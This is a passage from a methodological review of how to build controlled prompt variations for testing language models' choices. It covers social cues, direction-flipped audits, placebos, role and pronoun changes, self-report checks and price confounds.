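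None of these six models reasoned before answering, which may have strongly affected their results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles. Whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1, but had little effect on reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The 360 human participants were also less sensitive to the wording than the conversational models were.

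The same study compared stated odds with lists of past results, and conversational models again changed their choices more. But a list can change the odds as well as the format. In the study's example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 becomes a history with 15 wins in 20 rounds, or 75%. Fourteen wins would have matched the stated odds.

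## How can a social cue be added without adding something else?

A social cue usually can't be added without adding something else. A researcher can swap one name for another, but a remark about what other people chose is extra text. It makes one version longer than the other and usually names one of the options a second time. Researchers can address this by writing more versions, with remarks that match in length and in the option they repeat but carry a different message, and comparing those versions with each other.

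Gu and colleagues gave the model a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. In one version, they added "Most players have recently chosen the 50/50 gamble" just before the question. This tells the model what others did, but it also repeats the name of the gamble right before the model answers and turns a private choice into a game with other players. Any of these three changes could make the model gamble more often.

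### Three controls for one remark

The table shows the remark and its three controls, with invented rates of choosing the gamble.

| Version | Added sentence | Gamble rate |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | None | 30% |
| Remark for the gamble | Most players have recently chosen the 50/50 gamble. | 55% |
| Remark for the sure payment | Most players have recently chosen the sure $50. | 35% |
| Placebo | Most players have recently seen the 50/50 gamble. | 45% |

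The two remarks about what players chose form a direction-flipped pair, because they differ only in the option they favour. The last version is a placebo variant, a change of similar size and form that should not affect the decision.

The remark for the gamble raises the gamble rate by 25 points, but the placebo raises it by 15, so only 10 points come from what the remark says. A researcher who ran only the first two versions would attribute all 25 points to social influence. The remark for the sure payment lowers the rate by 10 points compared with the placebo, as intended, although the model still gambles more often than with no remark. If a second placebo that names the sure $50 also gives 45%, it makes no difference which option gets the extra mention.

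Researchers have to check a placebo's meaning as carefully as the cue's. "Most players have recently lost the 50/50 gamble" also differs from the original by one word, but it suggests that the odds are worse than stated.

Even the remaining 10 points may not be conformity. Copying other players would be sensible if they might know something about the game. The researcher could make that explanation less plausible by adding "All players know only what is written here" to every version.

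### A list of rivals

Gu and colleagues also added a social cue to their dating scenario. Playing Peter, GPT-4.1 had chosen Flora, who is more attractive, over Veronica, who earns more. When the prompt also listed which of the two women other men liked, the model chose Veronica. They conclude that social patterns outweigh the model's own preferences.

But the men on the list are Peter's rivals. If Steve likes Flora, Peter would have to compete for her, which could be a reason to choose Veronica whatever most men prefer. The question is about whom Peter likes, but the model may answer with whom he would pursue. The list also describes the men's looks. Steve is average-looking and likes Flora, while Tony is attractive and likes Veronica. Peter is attractive too, so the model may have concluded that attractive men choose Veronica.

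Three further versions would help to separate these explanations:

- The men live in another city and choose between two other women with the same looks and incomes. They still set an example, but they no longer compete with Peter.
- Each woman keeps the same number of admirers, but the men's descriptions trade places. This breaks the link between a man's looks and his choice.
- Veronica and Flora trade admirers. If the model follows the majority, the woman who gains admirers should become a more likely choice. If it avoids competition, she should become a less likely one.

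The list is also much longer than the remark in the lottery, so its placebo should be a list too, such as one of the same men and the films they like.

### An audit of seven kinds of cue

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used direction-flipped pairs on a large scale. They asked every question without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the matching cue towards option B. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning.

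The questions came from three sets. In the moral triage task, the model decides which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old people. The groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each has one to ten members. BBQ, an existing test of social bias, asks questions that the text doesn't answer. In one, a grandmother and her grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Blandfort and colleagues removed the "unknown" answer to force a choice. The third set, DailyDilemmas, contains everyday problems, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match.

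There were seven types of cue. In the triage task, they took these forms:

| Cue | Content when it favours group A |
|---|---|
| Survey | People in a recent survey preferred saving A over B |
| User preference | The user would personally prefer to save A |
| Weak evidence | The user thinks they heard somewhere that people tend to prefer saving A |
| Emotional appeal | It would make the user really happy if the model favoured A |
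| Virtue appeal | A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour A |
| Role-play | The model is told that it is a member of A |
| Examples | Three earlier questions in which A was chosen despite having fewer people |

In DailyDilemmas, the cues named a value, such as courage, instead of a group. The next table gives the main results. A condition is one model, with or without reasoning, given one type of cue on one contrast, such as young versus old. A condition counts as neutral if the choice rate without a cue did not differ significantly from 50%.

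| | Moral triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift from adding a cue | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average drift when rerunning the prompt without a cue | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Neutral conditions with significant asymmetry | 44.4% of 135 | 39.3% of 28 | 8.8% of 147 |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Significant effects in the wrong direction | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

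The shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the drift, so random variation can't explain them. On triage and BBQ, the team measured drift only for models without reasoning. In an extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose the older person in 47% of BBQ questions about positive traits. Adding one sentence about what a helpful assistant would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which person the sentence favoured.

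But drift is the wrong yardstick for the effect of a cue's message, because it doesn't show what any extra sentence would do.

### A worked example of asymmetry

Asymmetry means that a cue in one direction has a stronger effect than the matching cue in the other. Blandfort and colleagues measure it with odds, the rate of choosing one option divided by the rate of choosing the other. In their example, a model saves the young group in 60% of runs without a cue, 80% with a cue favouring the young and 55% with one favouring the old.

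The cue towards the young raises the odds of saving them from 60/40 to 80/20, or from 1.5 to 4. The cue towards the old raises the odds of saving the old from 40/60 to 45/55, or from 0.67 to 0.82. The strength of each cue, s, is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds:

s(young) = ln 4 − ln 1.5 = 0.98

s(old) = ln 0.82 − ln 0.67 = 0.20

asymmetry = s(old) − s(young) = −0.78

The negative sign means the model is easier to push towards the young. A test without cues would have shown only a mild preference for them.

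A model can look impartial without a cue and still respond very unevenly to cues in opposite directions. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time. Asymmetry can also be welcome, as when cues against a bias have more effect than cues that reinforce it. In BBQ questions about negative traits, models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues towards the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while cues towards the low-income person raised it only to 71%.

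Asymmetry has a second possible cause, which the formula makes visible. Let L₀ be the log-odds of choosing option B without a cue, and L_A and L_B the log-odds with a cue towards A and towards B. Then s(B) is L_B − L₀ and s(A) is L₀ − L_A, so:

asymmetry = L_A + L_B − 2L₀

This asymmetry is twice the distance between the no-cue result and the midpoint of the two cued results. A sentence that pushes the model towards B whatever it says will therefore produce asymmetry, even if the model responds equally to both messages. About 40% of neutral conditions are asymmetric, which could reflect uneven persuasion, an effect of mentioning the groups at all, or both. Only a placebo can separate these effects. On BBQ, the figure also comes from just 28 conditions, 11 of them asymmetric before correction and 8 after.

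### Cues that moved choices the wrong way

Blandfort and colleagues define a cue as backfiring when the model chooses the option it favours less often than with no cue. On triage, this happened most often with weak evidence (37.5% of significant effects), virtue appeals (31.4%) and surveys (30.9%). It was also more common when the cue opposed the model's existing preference (26.1%) than when it supported it (13.1%).

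Models differed widely in how often they moved the wrong way. GPT-5.2 without reasoning did so in about three-quarters of its significant effects on both triage and BBQ, while DeepSeek almost never did. On triage, the written reasoning of models that moved the wrong way often included arguments about fairness or discrimination. For example, some chose nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid favouring Americans.

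Backfiring is defined relative to the version without a cue, so it covers two different patterns. The table gives four results for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the last two from small pilots with more realistic scenarios.

| Option counted, and cue | No cue | Cue against it | Cue for it | Effect of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people, user preference | 42% | 11% | 26% | +15 points |
| Rich people, examples | 15% | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
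| Emergency patients who arrived on foot, chief doctor's preference | 47% | 88% | 81% | −7 points |
| Visa applicants from a Christian parish, past practice of the office | 89% | 98% | 11% | −87 points |

When users said they preferred to save old people, GPT-5.2 saved old people less often than with no cue, which counts as backfiring. But it saved them more often than when users said they preferred to save the young. The model followed the direction of the cue, but either remark also shifted it strongly towards saving the young. In the visa test, by contrast, the model did nearly the opposite of what each remark suggested. Reporting the rates with no cue and with each of the two cues lets readers tell these patterns apart.

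The examples may have added another cue. In all three, the chosen group was the smaller one, so they could teach models to choose the smaller group as well as to prefer a particular one. Blandfort and colleagues saw models infer such a rule from examples about gender. The rule would also explain the result for rich people, because it would weaken GPT-5.2's usual preference for the poor whichever group the examples favoured.

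### Irrelevant and reworded cues

To test whether models respond to what a cue says or only to the presence of a sentence, Blandfort and colleagues wrote irrelevant versions of four cues for the triage task. One cited a survey finding that group A listens to more jazz than group B. Another said that the user would be really happy if group A preferred the colour purple. The table averages the strength of the four cues, ignoring direction. A strength of 0.69 doubles the odds, which would raise a rate of 50% to 67%.

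| Model | Original cues | Irrelevant cues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 1.87 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reasoning | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to think step by step | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In most cases the cue's message matters, but irrelevant cues still have between a fifth and a half of the original effect. For Llama without reasoning, they have four-fifths of it. The averages also hide a problem with surveys, the cue most like the remark in the lottery. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the survey about jazz had a strength of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the survey about whom to save, so much of this model's response to surveys may have little to do with what they found.

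Some placebos were still partly relevant. The one for user preference said the user would like group A to go first in a board game, which still shows favour towards that group. It had the strongest effect of the four placebos in four of the six rows.

A second control tested models with reasoning, using nonsense that mentions neither group. The nonsense did not affect DeepSeek's choices. But a false sum at the end of the prompt made GPT-5.2 about 11 percentage points less likely to save poor people, and all three kinds of nonsense shifted Llama's choices between rich and poor people.

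Blandfort and colleagues also reworded the user-preference cue in ten ways, such as using capital letters, typing errors or the passive voice, for choices between young and old. GPT-5.2 saved the young 57% of the time without a cue and 63% to 78% of the time when the user preferred the old, so the cue backfired in every wording. Results for the other models varied more under the same cue. Llama saved the young between 0.1% and 28.7% of the time, depending on the wording. Grok did so 73% to 94% of the time, compared with 90% without a cue, so whether the cue appeared to backfire depended on the wording.

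### What reasoning changed

Reasoning made models less sensitive to some cues and more sensitive to others. On triage, it cut the average effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65%. On BBQ, the reduction was only 5% to 26%, and reasoning raised overall sensitivity in three of four models. The effect of the examples more than tripled on both sets. In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow.

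Missing answers make the result for examples harder to interpret. Qwen3 with reasoning gave no valid answer in 14.6% of runs when the examples favoured the poor and in 61.3% when they favoured the rich. The two halves of a direction-flipped pair therefore don't cover the same questions, and the effect measured from the remaining answers may be too large or too small.

### Facts that should change a decision

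A shift is a sign of unreliability only if the added words should have made no difference. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added three kinds of detail to 302 moral dilemmas, though not every dilemma suited all three. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader.

| Change | What it adds | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|
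| Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes | A new benefit | Yes, to anyone who weighs consequences |
| The hostages' screams are audible on a recording | Vivid detail, and perhaps urgency | Not much, since their distress is already obvious |
| The hostages are the decision-maker's family | A special relationship | Moral theories disagree |

Across 22 models, most of these changes made breaking the moral rule 5 to 15 points more likely. The average effect was largest for consequences, followed by emotion and then relationships. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the reverse order, with shifts of 8.3 points for consequences, 10.5 for emotion and 12.2 for relationships.

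Sauter and Schirmer say the first change makes benefits explicit and keeps the outcomes the same. In the hostage case, though, the original text never mentions further crimes, so a model that changes its answer may just be responding to a new fact.

All three changes favour breaking the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the study has no irrelevant additions for comparison. Some of the shift could therefore come from the extra text. This is least likely for relationships, where the edit mostly replaces words. Those scenarios average 38 words, compared with 36 for the originals, 46 for the versions with consequences and 49 for the emotional ones. For consequences and emotion, adding text that favours keeping the rule would help separate the effect of the cue from that of the extra text. The consequences version could say that killing the leader might provoke the gang into further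 crimes.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did include such controls in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed a short story before each moral question and varied the story's mood. The story might describe a picnic (positive), getting ready for work (neutral) or a foul smell (negative). They excluded extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They calculated choice rates from the models' token probabilities, so sampling noise did not affect the rates.

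The neutral stories served as placebos. In dilemmas with a clearly right answer, negative stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that answer by 30 points compared with no story. Compared with neutral stories, the drop was at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's 30-point drop came from adding a story at all.

By contrast, the mood of the story explains the whole effect when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. Negative stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with neutral stories.

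Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and in two models it made the effect larger. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3 4B much either. In one case, its written reasoning suggested that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. Mood is a sensible thing to consider when predicting what someone would do, though not when judging what they should do. The example shows how hard it is to write an addition with no bearing on a decision. Three of the four main models were very small, and the effects were consistently smaller on the fourth, GPT-4.1.

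### Can the model name what moved it?

Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 justified Kate's choice of partner without mentioning gender. Blandfort and colleagues tested self-reports more systematically in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning. After each model had chosen, they asked it whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice.

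In 78% of trials in conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Blandfort and colleagues conclude that models notice the cue but have no insight into their own reaction to it.

This figure mostly reflects one model, GPT-5.2, which produced 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. In the other 100, DeepSeek admitted an effect 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini sorted the replies into categories, and the team did not formally measure its accuracy.

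Many of the denials could also be true. A shift is measured over a set of runs, so it doesn't show whether the cue changed any single answer. When a user's preference for saving old people lowered GPT-5.2's rate of saving them from 42% to 26%, the cue may have changed as few as 16 answers in 100. In that case, the model would have chosen the same option in the other 84 without the cue, and its denials there would be true.

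On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported an effect in 79% of trials where the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% of those where it had backfired, possibly because the model rereads the conversation and checks whether its answer matches the cue. An outside observer could make the same check without knowing how the model reached its decision.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a single-factor test to check whether a model's explanations are faithful. The researcher edits one thing in the prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out an edit that changed the decision or cites one that made no difference. If each version is run only once, though, a random change of answer would make a good explanation look unfaithful.

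Asking for an explanation can introduce a second difference. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) inserts a cue whose effect the researchers have measured separately, then asks the model to explain an answer. A model that followed the cue explains its own choice, while one that resisted is asked to justify an answer it did not give. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of defending an answer the model did not choose, and only the first group provides self-reports about a real choice.

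Researchers can also ask the model for a prediction instead of a reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks the model to propose an edit to the text that would change its own answer, then tests whether the edit does so. It also measures the size of the edit, because a complete rewrite could change the answer without identifying the cause. In the lottery, a model that had chosen the gamble might propose deleting the remark about other players. The researcher already has the rate for that version. In the invented example, the model chooses the gamble 30% of the time without the remark and 55% with it, so the proposed edit would matter. The placebo would still be needed to show that 15 of those 25 points had nothing to do with what the other players chose.

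## What happens when the decision-maker's role changes?

A change of role usually changes several things at once, because "role" can refer to the grammatical person of the text, to who gains or loses, to what the model has to do, or to what kind of agent decides. The investment question shows how to change each one separately:

| Change | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Person | You have $10,000 to invest. | Dana has $10,000 to invest. |
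| Stake | The money is your own. | The money is a client's. |
| Task | Which option do you choose? | Which option do most people choose? |
| Identity | You are a human financial adviser. | You are an AI financial adviser. |

Many published comparisons change two or more of these together. For instance, the role-play cue in the triage task cast a model as a member of one of the groups, which gave it both an identity and a stake. The word "you" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the model itself, a character it plays or people in general.

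### Who wants equal bonuses?

Gu and colleagues tested role with a story about someone who contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses for everyone. The model picks the reason:

| | Colleague | You |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes less | your colleague | you |
| The demand | But he insists on equal bonuses | You insist on equal bonuses |
| Option A | Performance is hard to measure | The same |
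| Option B | He wants to maximize his payment | You want to maximize your payment |
| GPT-4.1's answer | B | A |

GPT-4.1 attributed self-interest to the colleague and a fairness argument to "you". The model had endorsed the principle of pay by contribution in general terms, but Gu and colleagues conclude that strategic motives overrode it.

The versions differ in more than the person. The word "but" appears only in the first, where it makes the demand sound unreasonable. The colleague is a man, while "you" has no stated gender. Equal bonuses would probably cost "you" money in the first version and earn "you" money in the second.

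Both options also explain a motive, so choosing either one doesn't show which pay rule the model favours. A model could favour pay by contribution and still predict that a low contributor would call equal bonuses fair.

Crossing person with stake requires versions in which the person contributed more than others. The motive question makes no sense there, because nobody demands a smaller bonus in order to maximise their pay. A choice between two pay rules works in every version:

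> According to the company's annual evaluation, Alex contributed 5% less than the rest of the team. The team can split its bonus equally or by contribution. Which should Alex ask for? A. An equal split. B. A split by contribution.

The researcher changes "Alex" to "you" for person and "less" to "more" for stake. Suppose the model picks the equal split at these rates:

| | Contributed 5% less | Contributed 5% more |
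|---|---|---|
| **Alex** | 40% | 30% |
| **You** | 70% | 20% |

The stake changes the rate of choosing equality by 50 points for "you" and by only 10 for Alex, so this model's choices mainly serve its own interests. The left column alone would suggest a stronger preference for equality when the model is "you", but in the right column "you" chooses equality less often than Alex does. If "you" had chosen equality 70% and 60% of the time, switching from Alex to "you" would have had an effect whatever the stake.

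In a second pair, Gu and colleagues keep the person the same and change the stake. Two customers receive free items, and "you" get the premium item in one version and the basic item in the other. The model then chooses whether it is more likely that the customer with the better item had purchased more or that companies discriminate between customers according to their price sensitivity. The first option has to change with the story, so the customer who had purchased more is "you" when you get the premium item and the other customer when you get the basic one.

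A useful comparison would have two strangers, Alex and Sam, swap items. If the answers barely change with that swap but do change with the swap involving "you", the model's own outcome probably matters. Either way, the question is about what is likely, so a shift would be a change in the model's beliefs about the facts, not its preferences.

### Taking sides in a dispute

One experiment in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating who the decision-maker is from what they have at stake. It used 131 personal disputes from an online forum, chosen because human raters disagreed about who was to blame. Models scored each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). In one comparison, they answered as an outside observer, as the narrator or as the narrator's opponent, using 100 randomly chosen personas. The last two rows of the table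 are calculated from the published averages.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |
| Narrator minus opponent | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Average of narrator and opponent, minus observer | −0.16 | +0.35 |

Each model shifted blame to the other party when it took a side. The prompt addresses the model as "you" in both the narrator's and the opponent's role, so the gap of about 1.5 points between the roles comes from the side the model was on. Averaging the two scores roughly cancels the effect of taking sides and leaves the effect of being involved at all. That effect is small, only slightly larger than the effect of reversing the order of the two possible answers, which moved the observers' scores by 0.13 points for GPT-4o and 0.34 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

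The prompt told the models to imagine being one of the parties, which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to argue that party's case. The result therefore doesn't show that the models felt any loyalty to their side.

### Changing only the pronouns

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, came closer to changing grammatical person alone. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 27 versions of each with different pronouns, names and gender markers. Nine models labelled every version fair or unfair.

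Most models labelled third-person sentences fair most often and second-person sentences least often. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, the most accurate model, labelled third-person sentences fair 5.3 points more often than first-person ones, and first-person sentences 7.0 points more often than second-person ones. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, the gap between second and third person was 36 points. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that text addressed to "you" often contains warnings or corrections, which might make models less likely to label it fair, but they did not test this.

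Some of these comparisons still change more than the grammatical person. A third-person sentence can indicate a woman with "she", while a second-person sentence needs an added phrase, "as a woman". That phrase can make her gender sound like the reason she deserves the raise. Grok called the "she" versions fair 17 points more often than the matching "you" versions, and the phrase may explain part of the gap. Comparing "I" with "you" without gender markers avoids this problem.

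Changing the pronoun can also change the speaker's stake. If "I deserve a raise" becomes "She deserves a raise", the speaker may no longer stand to gain.

### From acting to observing

In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grammatical person on a decision with higher stakes, based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. An android helping the police can obtain information that might save human lives, but only by shooting another android. They ran seven models on five versions of the scene, from a short text to a replay of the game with images and dialogue. They then rewrote each prompt in the third person and ran it 118 times per model. The table shows some of the shooting rates.

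| Model | Version | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Text only | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| o3 | Text only | 87.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | Text only | 77.1% | 24.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | Text and dialogue | 27.1% | 94.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Game replay | 39.0% | 91.5% |

Switching from the first person to the third changed the shooting rate significantly in 13 of the 35 comparisons after correction for multiple tests, raising it in five and lowering it in eight. For GLM-4.5V, the direction of the change depended on whether the prompt included dialogue. In 11 of the 35 comparisons, the first-person rate was already below 1%, so switching to the third person could hardly have lowered it.

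The rewrite changed the task as well as the grammatical person. The first-person prompt told the model it had to choose an option, while the third-person prompt asked which option it preferred. A model might prefer that the android obtain the information but still decline to shoot when it plays the android. Asking "What should you do?" in the first-person version and "What should the android do?" in the third-person version would make the tasks more alike.

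### Judging, predicting and deciding

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) changed the task on purpose. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a person they may know, from a stranger to a family member. The study asked six models three questions:

- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

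The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary at four levels of severity. Each question had 432 prompts, and each prompt was run three times. The models answered that reporting was right, and that they would report, at average rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. In one case, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend's burglary was right but that people would not report it.

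The study concludes that the models' own decisions follow rigid moral rules and largely ignore personal ties, but the wording of the prompt could also explain this result. The witness is "someone" and the offender is "their best friend", so when the model is asked "Do you report it?", it is deciding about another person's friend and has no personal tie to ignore. A fairer test would be "You see your best friend breaking into a house. Do you report it?"

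The study's check against human judgement has a similar mismatch. The study checked the models' predictions about people against the decisions of four annotators, who judged whether each of 80 cases should be reported. Their task was closer to the first question than to the second.

Changing the decision-maker's role can also change how they learned of an event. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people who judged a doctor's response to fraudulent billing. One group read that it had happened recently in their own team, and the other that they had heard about it later. The second group rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower on a six-point scale, while the models' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points. But the two groups of people also differed in age, recruitment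 and the share of students, so Wu and Dreher do not attribute the human difference to perspective.

### A human or an AI decision-maker

The *ABHBench* comparison doesn't test the effect of the decision-maker's identity, because the decision-maker is an android in both versions. Replacing it with a human detective would test this, but it would also change the decision-maker's relationship to the victim. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained why it would not shoot, it considered what it owed other androids "as an android myself", a reason a human detective could not give.

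Separating the effect of the decision-maker's identity from the effect of its relationship to the victim requires four versions, with a human or an android deciding whether to shoot a human or an android. If the decision-maker's identity matters in itself, changing it should have a similar effect with either victim. If the relationship matters, the model should be more reluctant to shoot when the decision-maker and victim are both human or both androids.

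"You are a human adviser" also requires more role-play from the model than "You are an AI adviser" does. Writing both prompts in the third person avoids this difference, as in "A human adviser manages a client's $10,000" and "An AI adviser manages a client's $10,000". The model may still respond as if the human has legal duties or experience that the AI lacks. Stating in both versions that the adviser has the same information, authority and track record would make this less likely.

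### When a model rewrites the story

Changing the perspective of a long story means editing nearly every sentence, so researchers often have a language model do it. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts, and four other models judged who was at fault.

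| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 8.3% |
| Small irrelevant edits | 7.5% |
| Rewritten in the first person | 21.3% |
| Rewritten in the third person | 27.3% |

The posts were already in the first person, so the 21.3% cannot come from a change of person. Under the first-person template, Gemini had to remove references to Reddit and the forum's slang, and end with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The third-person template also required "clear and neutral language" and called the author "the main person", so it removed the author's tone and attempts at persuasion along with the word "I".

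The answer labels also changed, from the forum's own abbreviations for the original posts, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole", to labels such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault" for the rewritten ones. In a separate test on unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict. Changes to the instructions could therefore account for much of the apparent effect of perspective.

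Gemini sometimes changed relationships, even though both templates included an instruction not to. One post began "I dated my ex", and the third-person version called him "their partner". The story was about who should keep a chair after a break-up, so the change could affect the verdict.

Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. They agreed much less about unintended changes, which one found in 19 posts and the other in 8. Only one post was on both lists, so they disagreed on 25. A single reader would have missed many of the 26 posts with possible problems.

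Comparing the two rewritten versions with each other, as in the *RATE* study, would avoid some of these problems, because rewriting removes the Reddit slang from both. For this comparison, the third-person template should drop its request for neutral language, and both versions should use the same answer labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even careful rewrites can alter how responsible or distant the people in a story seem.

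Short sentences need checking too. Fernandes and colleagues used LLaMA 3.3 70B to change the pronouns, found errors, and then checked and corrected 3,850 sentences by hand. Even a correct pronoun change could make a sentence ambiguous. "I keep him healthy" is clear, but in "he keeps him healthy" the reader can't always tell which person each pronoun refers to. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the pronouns with the same name in every version of the sentence.

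### When a different answer is right

Whether a role change should alter the answer depends on which of the four things changed. If the facts are the same, a judgement about fairness should not depend on whether the text uses "I" or "she". For example, a pay rule that is fair when Alex contributed less is also fair when "you" contributed less.

A personal stake in the outcome shouldn't sway a judge, but it can properly affect a personal choice, since people may take risks with their own money that they would not take with someone else's. Changing the task from judging what people should do to predicting what they will do usually calls for a different answer, because people often don't do what they should. For example, a model that predicted that everyone would report their relatives to the police would forecast poorly, even if reporting them were the right thing to do.

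The decision-maker's identity matters when it brings different duties or powers. A doctor may have to keep a secret that a friend could share, and an AI system may lack the authority to carry out a decision that a human manager could. If a prompt gives both decision-makers the same duties, information and authority, any remaining change in the model's preference is harder to justify.

Gu and colleagues consider sensitivity to context useful where a model has to adapt, and less desirable in areas such as legal judgement, where people expect consistency. Before the first run of a role-change test, the researcher should therefore write down the principles and the answer each one recommends in each version. An unchanged choice can also be a problem. If a client has asked for safe investments, a model that gambles as often with the client's money as with its own is ignoring an instruction that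 should have changed its choice.

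## Does the model hold everything else fixed?

The model may not hold everything else fixed, even when a file comparison confirms that two prompts differ by only one word. The comparison can't show what the model assumes about facts that neither prompt mentions. If one prompt raises the price of a carton of milk, the model may also assume that rival brands cost more and that the milk is fresher.

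### A price that changed other facts

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ran into this problem when they used a language model to simulate shoppers. They tested one popular product from each of 40 grocery and household categories at 11 prices, from zero to twice its usual price at Walmart. They ran a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini 50 times for each product and price, and each prompt mentioned only one price for the product.

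One set of prompts gave a product's current price and asked the model to fill in what the customer had paid last time, the price of a rival brand, or the number of days until the product expired. All three answers rose with the current price. In a real experiment, changing the current price can't change what a customer paid last time.

Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy the product, and asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a similar question. They excluded nine people who failed attention checks. The share of people willing to buy fell as the price rose, but the share of the model's answers that were yes rose at first and then fell, even when the versions with a free product were left out.

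The filled-in facts may explain the rise, because a shopper has a reason to leave milk on the shelf if its low price implies that it is about to expire. But the fill-in answers came from separate prompts, so they don't prove that expiry dates affected the model's purchase decisions. Unlike the model, each person saw all 40 products at random prices, some free and some at double the usual price, and may have realised that the prices were artificial.

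In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, found similar changes in newer models. They told six models to play a person of a given age and sex, then varied part of the conversation. In one test, they changed a leading statement before a political survey question. In two others, an AI assistant either praised or criticised a book or film. They asked the simulated person about fixed traits, such as race and citizenship, and about political views. The answers often differed between versions, as if a different person were answering. Race and citizenship are the best checks, because a leading statement could change what a real person says about politics.

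In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, showed very little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that models better at working out unstated context are more prone to the problem, in which case it won't disappear as models improve. The survey test doesn't fit this pattern, though, because Gemma 3 4B had the largest difference there.

### Setting a price and seeing a price

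Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. When a prompt gives a product's price as $10, the question could be what customers would do if someone set the price at $10, or what they do when the price happens to be $10. An invented example shows why the answers differ. A shop sells cold drinks in a place where hot and cool weeks are equally common. It charges $10 in 80% of hot weeks and 20% of cool weeks, and $8 the rest of the time.

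| Share of customers who buy | At $8 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|
| In hot weeks | 70% | 60% |
| In cool weeks | 40% | 30% |
| When an experimenter sets the price at random | 55% | 45% |
| When an observer looks up weeks with that price | 46% | 54% |

In any given week, the higher price lowers purchases by 10 points. But most of the $10 weeks are hot, so an observer finds that purchases are 8 points higher at $10. Gui and Toubia express the relationship between the two as:

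observed slope = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

Here β is the effect of one extra dollar, D is the price, and U is everything else that affects purchases. The last term measures how much U varies with the price. In the shop, β is −5 points per dollar and the weather adds 9, so the observed slope is +4. If an experimenter sets the price at random, the weather no longer varies with the price, so the last term is zero.

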